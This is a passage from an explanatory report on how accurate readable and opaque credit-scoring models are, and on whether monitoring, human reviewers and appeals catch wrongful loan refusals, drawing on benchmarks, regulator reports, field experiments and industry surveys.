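| The same six, 0.25% default | Logistic regression, 0.689 | CatBoost, 0.683 | −0.6 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Logistic regression, 0.719 | Boosted trees, 0.775 | 5.6 |
| Pratama and Tseng's loan applications | Logistic regression, 0.866 | Random forest, 0.940 | 7.3 |
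| Lending Club | Logistic regression, 0.665 | Boosted trees, 0.669 | 0.3 |
| Lending Club | Explainable boosting machine, 0.674 | Boosted trees, 0.669 | −0.6 |

A gap of five points matters. In the worked example, going from 0.716 to 0.770 would prevent about 800 defaults. In Pratama and Tseng's test, logistic regression missed 103 more defaults than the random forest and refused 570 good applicants, compared with the forest's 44.

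Some of these gaps probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Pratama and Tseng, like Baesens and colleagues, entered each numeric input into logistic regression as a straight-line term, so an extra thousand of income had the same effect at every income level. Most real scorecards instead group income into bands, which allows its effect to vary. However, Kanziga and colleagues describe a scorecard with banded inputs and still report a large gap, so banding may not be enough.

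The small gap on Lending Club may be partly due to how the models were tested. Schwartz and colleagues built their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones, as a lender would have to. Many benchmarks instead test on a random sample from the same period as the training data, which may favour complex models that have learned short-lived patterns. But this is a single data set, and the researchers did not tune their models extensively, which could have reduced the accuracy of the boosted trees in particular.

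Complex models also vary in how well they handle scarce data. When only one loan in 400 defaulted, CatBoost fell behind logistic regression, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.718 and stayed ahead of both. With 750 past loans to learn from, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. So the case for an opaque model may be strongest for a new product or a small portfolio, where the bank also has the least evidence to check the model with.

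A model can rank applicants well and still misjudge their probabilities of default. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, whereas the errors of logistic regression almost cancelled out. A lender that only ranks applicants can tolerate this, but a bank that used the uncorrected figures to calculate its capital would hold too little. Baesens and colleagues note that lenders can recalibrate the probabilities. They also ask whether explanations of such a model would remain stable if the lender supplied different past loans. If not, the reasons given to an applicant would depend partly on which other borrowers' records the lender had included.

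### Readable models that are more flexible than scorecards

The explainable boosting machine in the table replaces each straight-line term in a scorecard with a curve:

Score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(utilisation) + f₃(missed payments) + …

The program builds each curve f from many small trees that use only one input at a time. An analyst can print the curves, and a lender can subtract one applicant's points from another's exactly, as with the original scorecard. If two inputs interact, the developer can add a table of points for that pair. The altered scorecard would need one such table, because a missed payment lost the applicant more points at high utilisation.

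Schwartz and colleagues found that ten of their 87 inputs were enough to match the accuracy of the full boosted-tree model. Adding up to nine interactions between inputs improved accuracy by at most 0.4% on another common measure. One interaction looked wrong because it implied that people with high salaries and small loans were riskier than people with low salaries and large loans. The researchers could see this and leave the interaction out because the model was readable.

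*Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026) compares a readable mortgage-default model made of curves with one that adds a neural network to capture whatever the curves miss. Here too, the differences were modest. The neural network improved the ranking mainly in the earliest periods, and it sometimes made the probabilities slightly worse.

These results fit an older one from 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO held a public contest to explain black-box models, using about 10,000 applications for credit secured on people's homes. Rudin's team at Duke entered a directly readable model instead and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data. But Kanziga and colleagues report that a well-known 2015 benchmark of 41 methods found that combinations of models beat logistic regression by three to five points. Both findings can hold if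 most of the gap comes from curved relationships and a few interactions between variables, which logistic regression lacks but other readable models can include.

To show that its complex model is clearly better, a bank should therefore compare it with the best readable model it can build. Beating a plain logistic regression by five points shows only that a linear model fits the data badly. Many benchmarks make only this comparison. The 33 methods that Baesens and colleagues tested did not include an explainable boosting machine.

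### Keeping the scorecard and adding a correction

Kanziga and colleagues tried to get the accuracy of boosted trees without abandoning the scorecard. Their hybrid starts with the scorecard's predicted chance of default and adds a correction from boosted trees, which learn to predict the scorecard's errors. On the Taiwanese data it matched boosted trees (0.776 against 0.775). For each customer, they calculate how much of the prediction is readable:

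ρ = |s| ÷ (|s| + |c|)

Here s is the scorecard's prediction and c is the correction. They call a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9, and driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7. A correction that adds 5 percentage points gives a ρ of 0.92 when the scorecard predicts 60%, but 0.62 when it predicts 8%.

Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese customers had fully interpretable predictions, so most of the hybrid's scores still needed some explanation after the fact. These customers were mostly very risky, and 69.5% of them defaulted. A lender is most likely to refuse such customers, so it is convenient that their predictions are the interpretable ones. But Kanziga and colleagues point out that this pattern comes partly from the formula, which gives a higher ρ when the scorecard's prediction is high.

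They also tested the hybrid on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. It relied mainly on the opaque part 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more often for people with at most primary education than for those with more. There was almost no difference between men and women. If the same happened in lending, the people with the least schooling would get the least readable decisions. However, the model was predicting who had a bank account, not who would default. Groups with fewer accounts get lower predictions, and the formula gives lower predictions a lower ρ, so the formula itself may have produced part of the disparity.

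### Constrained trees, and who gains or loses from them

Boosted trees can be constrained so that, for example, more missed payments never improve a score. This prevents some absurd reasons for refusal but does not make the model directly readable.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the cost on five data sets, using three boosted-tree programs. The average loss of AUC, relative to the unconstrained model, was:

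| Data | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit (US consumers) | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German loans | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The German test covered only 300 people, too few to show whether any accuracy was lost. On the Polish data, the constraints also increased the average squared error of the predicted probabilities by 12.9%, so looking only at AUC would have understated the loss of accuracy. Consumer lenders with many loans seem to lose very little accuracy, provided they constrain only inputs whose direction of effect is clear.

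The average loss of accuracy does not show which borrowers a constraint affects. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on Lending Club data with and without constraints and compared the predictions for each borrower. The constraints pulled predictions towards the average. They also lowered predicted risk more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model was less accurate.

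In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report a loss of accuracy in the second decimal place. That is more than Koklev found on data from the same platform, perhaps because the two studies used different inputs and constraints. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso add that the constrained model gave worse scores to some borrowers whom the unconstrained model rated as low risk, often younger people with higher incomes.

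Whether anyone is refused as a result depends on how the lender uses the scores. If a constraint raised one borrower's predicted risk from 4% to 6% and lowered another's from 40% to 34%, the first would still rank as safer, and a lender that always approved the safest 80% might approve the same people. But a lender that set interest rates by predicted risk would charge the first borrower more and the second less. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that, in principle, the constraints would not harm people's access to credit, but they do not claim that every borrower's interest rate would stay the same.

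### What people in the industry want

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including developers, managers and analysts. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the order. They describe the result as a three-way tension. Interviewees mostly treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system, while ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use it.

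One interviewee had built a credit model from unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The bank expanded its credit card base by 40% using this opaque model, but nobody reported how a readable model would have done with the same data. The business team was used to regression coefficients and could not understand the SHAP charts, so the interviewee had to translate them into simple descriptions of how each factor affected the score.

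Two employees of another bank said that European authorities do not allow black boxes for decisions. The European Banking Authority's published advice is less strict. If banks believe the rule is stricter than it is, they may reject complex models without measuring how much accuracy they lose.

The study is exploratory. The researchers found interviewees through their own network, social media and referrals. Most interviewees worked for European institutions, and nobody verified what they said. The researchers chose not to analyse the rankings statistically. The interviews are useful for showing how people in finance think about the choice, but they are not evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

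### Whether a small gain is worth having

A very large lender has good reason to care about one point of AUC. Under the worked example's assumptions, one more point would let a lender with 5 million applicants prevent about 7,650 defaults and save $38 million. Borrowers may benefit too, because the readable model refuses some who would have repaid. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research by Alonso and Carbo in which machine learning could reduce a bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%, although that saving is prudent only if the model's probabilities are right.

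For a credit union with 2,000 applicants, the same point prevents three defaults and saves about $15,000. The credit union would probably spend more than that validating and monitoring a complex model.

One could instead argue that even the large lender's gain is too small to outweigh the loss of reasons. In the worked example, the lender refuses 20,000 people. If 1% of them were refused because somebody else's debts were recorded as theirs, that is 200 people, compared with the 153 defaults that the extra point prevents. A benchmark treats the recorded data as correct, so it does not measure the benefit of letting those people find the mistake. A lender using a complex model can still give at least some of them useful reasons, because it can check a stated reason by running the model again. But those reasons are less exact, and applicants cannot see how the factors combine.

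This second reading seems better supported for ordinary consumer loans, where the data is a table of facts about each applicant. Researchers comparing complex models with flexible readable ones have found modest or near-zero gaps in accuracy, and a lender can't count on a gain of that size lasting when its customers or the economy change. But there are few such comparisons, and a lender that finds a steady gap of several points on its own later loans would have a reasonable case for the complex model.

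### Text, transactions and fraud

The gap is likely to be wider when the data do not start out as a table. Baesens and colleagues report that neural networks have done very well with text, networks of borrowers, and records that change over time. They cite PRAGMA, a model that learns from raw banking events. Its developers report large improvements in credit scoring and fraud detection on internal tests.

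A scorecard can use a list of 3,000 card payments only after somebody summarises it in columns, such as the number of payments to new recipients in the past day, and the summary may leave out the order or timing that reveals a fraud. Fraudsters also change their methods, so existing columns may miss new patterns. A bank could recover some of the lost accuracy by using a neural network to find useful patterns and adding them as columns to a readable model. *findr* (2026) describes another compromise, which adds a linear formula for the ordinary inputs to a neural network that can process text. Only the formula's share of the score is readable.

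The evidence here is limited because the reported gains are often measured on a firm's private data, and few studies test a carefully built readable model on the same transactions. The benchmarks above also provide little information about insurance pricing or claims.

Even for ordinary loans, researchers usually know whether people repaid only if some lender approved them. A complex model may rank these borrowers better than a readable one does without also ranking refused applicants better, and it is refused applicants who are owed reasons. A lender could test this by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

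## Do monitoring and human review catch wrong decisions?

A lender that adopts a complex model usually promises to monitor its results and have people check some of its decisions. An accurate reason for a refusal lets the applicant find a mistake in her own case, so monitoring and review can replace that reason only if they also find such mistakes.

Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20% of them. A defect in the way it matches credit files then makes it refuse another 200 people whom it should have approved. In an average month the lender handles about 8,333 applications, and the defect adds about 17 refusals, which raises the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points. But the monthly rate also varies by chance, typically by

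√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 8,333) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

The defect raises the refusal rate by about 0.2 points, less than half of the typical monthly variation. If the lender investigates whenever the rate is more than 0.88 points above normal (twice the typical variation), it will investigate in about 6% of months with the defect and 2% of months without it. The lender would need about 19 months of figures before the extra refusals amounted to twice the chance variation. By then, changes in the mix of applicants would probably have moved the rate by more than 0.2 points.

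The lender could instead have staff recheck 2,000 refusals chosen at random. About 1% of the year's 20,200 refusals are wrong, so the sample should include about 20 wrong ones. At ten minutes a file, the work would take 333 hours, which is manageable for a lender of this size.

Recognising a wrong refusal is harder. If the reviewers recognise half of those in the sample, they find ten, which may be enough for the lender to trace the fault they share and search for the other 190. If the reviewers recognise only 5%, they find one on average and have a 37% chance of finding none.

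Reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 2,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong ones but object to 5% of the correct ones. They will flag 16 wrong refusals and 99 correct ones, so 86% of their objections will be mistaken. A manager who looked into a handful of the objections could easily conclude that the model was fine and stop reading the rest.

The merged credit file is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch, because she sees the same missed payment that the model used and agrees with the refusal.

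### What monitoring does catch

Monitoring works much better when a fault is large or affects one group of people. These are some other faults that the same lender might have:

| Fault | Change in the monthly refusal rate (points) | Typical chance variation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong refusals a year, spread over all applicants | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| The same 200, all in a group of 2,000 applicants | 10, within the group | 3.1 |
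| Customers change, and the model refuses 22% | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| A broken data feed makes the model refuse everyone for one working day | 3.8 | 0.44 |

The lender would probably notice any of the last three within a month, and the broken feed within hours if it watched the daily figures. In the second row, the wrongly refused people might all have recently changed their surnames, which would explain why the lender matched them with the wrong files. But the lender would see the 10-point jump only if it had thought to track that group. It could track 100 groups to be safe, but if it set the alarm for each at twice the chance variation, it would get about two false alarms a month.

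Monitoring also shows when a model's predictions are wrong for approved applicants. If the lender expects 5% of 80,000 loans to default and 5.5% do, that is 400 extra defaults, when chance typically shifts the total by about 62. This check can't identify applicants who were wrongly refused, because they have no loan to default on.

### The Apple Card investigation

New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, used statistical testing on a large scale in the Apple Card case. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar difference. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes what it found when it examined Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

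The regulator searched several thousand pages of records for signs that the bank had deliberately judged women by a different standard. It also ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate how strongly sex was associated with the outcome when other characteristics were held equal. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or in effect.

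At the regulator's request, the bank also explained its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case it could name the factors, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The spouses often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

So the bank had the reasons but had not given them to its customers. The entrepreneur said that a customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits. The regulator notes that the law required the bank to explain refusals, but not the size of a limit it had granted. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal. Within days of the publicity, the bank dropped the waiting period, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

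The regression could not have shown why an individual customer's limit was low. It also relied on the recorded data being correct. If equal numbers of men and women had been denied cards because of merged credit files, the comparison between the sexes would have come out the same.

The regulator also accepted that a lawful score can perpetuate past discrimination, because income and credit history reflect that discrimination. Comparing people with equal credit histories does not capture this effect.

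### Professionals who oversee a biased AI

Statistical tests work on totals, so catching a single wrong decision falls mainly to reviewers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well reviewers do this in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

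The loan applicants were members of the public who had earlier played a game. Each received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained models to predict, from a few personal facts, who would return a lot. Each banker then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and was paid according to what one of the chosen applicants had returned. The hiring version worked the same way, but with a test of adding numbers instead of the lending game.

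Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. Everyone with an AI could see how it graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not defer much to either AI. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals earned no more than the people who had no AI, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

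Despite this independence, the professionals adopted the AI's biases while gaining little from its accuracy. Professionals without an AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led professionals to discriminate against Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

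A real loan officer might do better than the bankers in the experiment, who had only a few euros at stake and could not phone an applicant or ask for a payslip. The experiment also doesn't show whether explanations helped, since both groups with an AI received them. The explanations came from LIME, which did little better than chance on complex credit models in Blattner and Spiess's tests, though the models in this experiment had at most six inputs.

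In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, the researchers found two further obstacles. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also said they seldom learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

### Loan officers who can overrule a model

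In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) randomly assigned real car loan applications to human or automated underwriting. The loans underwritten by the machine earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

That experiment compared people to a machine, but a reviewer works with one. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that lend to their business customers by letting them pay later. An outside firm, Credit2B, used a neural network to recommend a credit line for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the companies an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended line based on their own expertise and private information.

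Companies with the slider departed further from the model, and their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other companies' customers. However, the improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk except where several suppliers were competing for a customer. In those cases, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders.

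The most likely explanation is that people help when they have information the model lacks. A supplier who has dealt with a small workshop for years may know that its owner always pays in the end, but a clerk who sees only the model's input data has no such advantage. The study also covered only a short period, and it compared more discretion with less rather than with none, because companies without the slider could still depart from the recommendation.

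Newer evidence from China fits this explanation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a company that lends to small businesses. An AI used to decide every application, but after regulators capped interest rates, it rejected so many that the company brought back loan officers in 2023. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to make a recommendation. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

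The officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. For each approved loan, the researchers compared the profit with an estimate of what the AI's recommendation would have earned. On average, the officers' decisions lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They improved the result in 52% of cases, but the effect varied widely, so the average combines substantial gains and losses.

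Officers added more value when their notes recorded something learned in conversation, such as the reason for a lawsuit or a family's willingness to help with the debt. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they may have had weekly targets to meet. They also did worse at the busiest hours, in the half hour before dinner, and when they lacked experience in the borrower's industry.

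In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it rated its officers. After that, personal connections and Friday targets did less harm, and information from conversations helped more. But complexity and tiredness became more harmful, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about.

The study covers only approved loans, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the officers turned away, which is a serious gap for this question. Still, officers approved many people whom the AI would have refused, and although some of those loans will have been bad, the average cost was small. This suggests that a human with real authority can save many applicants from being wrongly refused.

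### Do explanations help the reviewer?

If reviewers do better with an explanation of the model's recommendation, a lender cannot simply replace explanations with human review. The most relevant evidence comes from a field experiment in which Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, varied whether the people evaluating real loans could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation.

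In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that seeing the factors changed which recommendations the evaluators overruled, though it did not greatly change how often they disagreed with the algorithm. They became better at spotting cases where the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent, and overruling it in those cases tended to improve the decision. They wrongly refused fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. An evaluator would have good reason to look again if, for instance, a model recommended refusal while listing a long, spotless payment record among its main factors.

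The algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases, and disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. A made-up example shows why being selective matters. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them wrongly. An evaluator who overrules 50 refusals at random will, on average, correct one wrong refusal and approve 49 people who should not have a loan. If she instead overrules 50 refusals whose reasons look contradictory, and ten of them are wrong, she corrects ten wrong refusals and approves 40 people who should not have a loan.

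Other experiments have been less encouraging. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites a laboratory study by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify or improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after getting an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

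The difference may come from the kind of explanation. Explaining how an algorithm works helps a reviewer understand the model but gives her little to check in an individual case. Lu's evaluators saw the factors behind each recommendation and could compare them with the file. They were also evaluating real loans, which may matter just as much, and no study here tested both kinds of explanation on the same people.

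Lu's result depends on the explanation being faithful. A tool that always produced a sensible-looking list of factors would remove the contradictions that the evaluators relied on, giving them less reason to recheck the cases the model got wrong. Fluent prose from a language model poses the same danger. A bank therefore may not be able to rely on human review to make up for a poor explanation, because the explanation can weaken the review.

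### Doubts about the human in the loop

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (May 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, doubted that reviewing individual outputs was adequate. They thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability, with people responsible for the whole process.

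The evidence on reviewers supports the doubt, and holding an executive accountable has a clear advantage. A reviewer who finds a merged credit file can correct one refusal, but the executive can change the rule for matching files, order a search for other victims, or withdraw the model.

But the executive first has to learn that something is wrong. An executive accountable for 20,200 refusals sees much the same monthly chart as everyone else, and the chart doesn't reveal the 200 wrong ones. Accountability gives the executive a motive to look for mistakes, but the information still has to come from reviewers, complaints or tests.

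Firms may also divide responsibility among too many people. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% of firms in a British survey had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies. When three people share responsibility for a credit model, each may assume that another has checked the refusals.

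Three partners at the accounting firm Grant Thornton offer a more practical test in International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026). They argue that directors need to know where an AI system affects decisions, how far it can act by itself, which controls apply to it and when somebody would step in. A board can easily check the last of these by asking what refusal rate or number of upheld complaints would lead somebody to stop the model, and who that person is.

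The FSB still sees a role for human review. According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's sound practices describe six forms of oversight, ranging from a person approving every decision to people handling only the exceptions. Firms should choose among them based on the risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use.

That is sensible, but it could lead a bank to require the most human approval where the model is hardest to explain. People did worst on complicated loans in both the car loan experiment and the Chinese data. If the opaque model also handles the complicated cases, the bank will depend most on its reviewers where they are least reliable.

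### Do firms have the safeguards?

All of this depends on a firm understanding its AI well enough to know what to monitor. But nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had only a "partial understanding" of it, as Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* also reported.

The two regulators published a new survey, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. It drew 196 responses, and 105 firms answered the full set of questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of those 105 had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half periodic reviews of their systems. Many firms evidently have AI policies but don't routinely check whether their systems still work.

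Outside suppliers make the problem worse. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. The overall share was 33% in the 2024 survey, but the regulators caution against close comparisons because different firms answered the two surveys.

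Most of these firms keep people in charge of sensitive decisions. Although 80% of the 105 firms had deployed AI agents, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes or planned to within a year. British customers therefore depend heavily on how well people make decisions with an AI's help.

A global survey from the same month found much weaker controls. FT Longitude questioned 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in a project with SAS and Microsoft. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, gives the main results:

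| Finding | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| AI governance fully operational and embedded | 18% |
| Real-time monitoring for model drift | 19% |
| No defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits | 42% |
| No dedicated policy on AI model risk | 26% |
| At least one language model developed or operating outside formal governance | 92% |
| Leaders willing to use a black box if it performed better | 63% |

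SAS sells risk software and Microsoft sells AI services, so both profit if banks think their own controls are inadequate. Some of the questions also set a standard that a good lender might reasonably not meet. Defaults take months to appear, so a lender that checks its credit model monthly instead of in real time may lose very little.

The missing kill switches are harder to excuse, because a bank that has not decided when or how it would stop a model cannot offer its ability to stop the model as a safeguard. The leaders in the last row would accept a black box for better performance, but most of their banks lack the embedded governance that is supposed to make a black box acceptable. Even if the true figures are considerably better than those in the sponsors' survey, a supervisor should ask to see a bank's safeguards working before accepting them in place of an explanation.

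### Making review more effective

A lender helps its reviewers most by giving them information the model did not have. The Chinese officers got it from conversations, and the suppliers with the slider already knew their customers. For a consumer loan, it might come from a call to the applicant, a recent payslip or a second credit bureau's file. Any of these could expose the merged credit file, which looks normal in the lender's own records.

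A reviewer can also record her own view before she sees the model's recommendation, so she can't defer to the model when forming it. The lender then learns how often her view differs from the model's recommendation. She could next look at the model's reasons and check them against the file, as Lu's evaluators did. None of these studies tested that sequence, and it takes longer.

Good reviews probably have to take time, which makes them expensive. If each of the 2,000 reviews included a half-hour conversation, like those at the Chinese company, they would take 1,000 hours instead of 333. A lender with a limited budget may do better to review 700 files properly than to rush through 2,000. It should also spread the work out, since tired officers added less value.

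Reviewers need the authority to change a decision and some protection when they use it. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of approvals will tend to approve too many loans, while one who is blamed only for defaults will tend to refuse too many, because nobody learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Lu recommends that banks set rules for when staff may overrule a recommendation and regularly check how overrides affect wrongful refusals and bad approvals. Gaudeul and colleagues also want firms to monitor overrides for bias.

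Walter argues that firms should use human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. A lender can test its reviewers by giving them files with known mistakes, which also lets it estimate how many real errors they miss. Suppose they catch ten of 50 planted mistakes, or 20%. If they also find four real errors among the 2,000 sampled refusals, the sample probably contains about 20, and the year's refusals about 200. This estimate is rough, and it will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones.

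Appeals let applicants, who know the most about their own cases, point out mistakes. Suppose the notice tells each refused applicant the true reasons, and 30% of the 200 wrongly refused people recognise a mistake and appeal, along with 5% of the other 20,000. The lender then reviews 1,060 appeals and 60 of them involve a wrong refusal. That is three times as many wrong refusals as in the random sample of 2,000, with about half as many reviews. Many of the appellants will also have sent proof.

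Now suppose that the notice is vague, so wrongly refused applicants have no more reason to appeal than other refused applicants, and 5% of each group appeals. The lender gets 1,010 appeals, and ten of them, or 1%, involve a wrong refusal, which is the same share as in refusals picked at random.

A lender that relies on appeals still needs to review some refusals that nobody has contested. The New York regulator noted that the people who first complained about the Apple Card generally had no trouble getting credit elsewhere, and that almost all later complainants came forward because the result surprised them. Someone whom lenders have often refused may not be surprised by another refusal, and so may not contest it, even if it is based on somebody else's debts.
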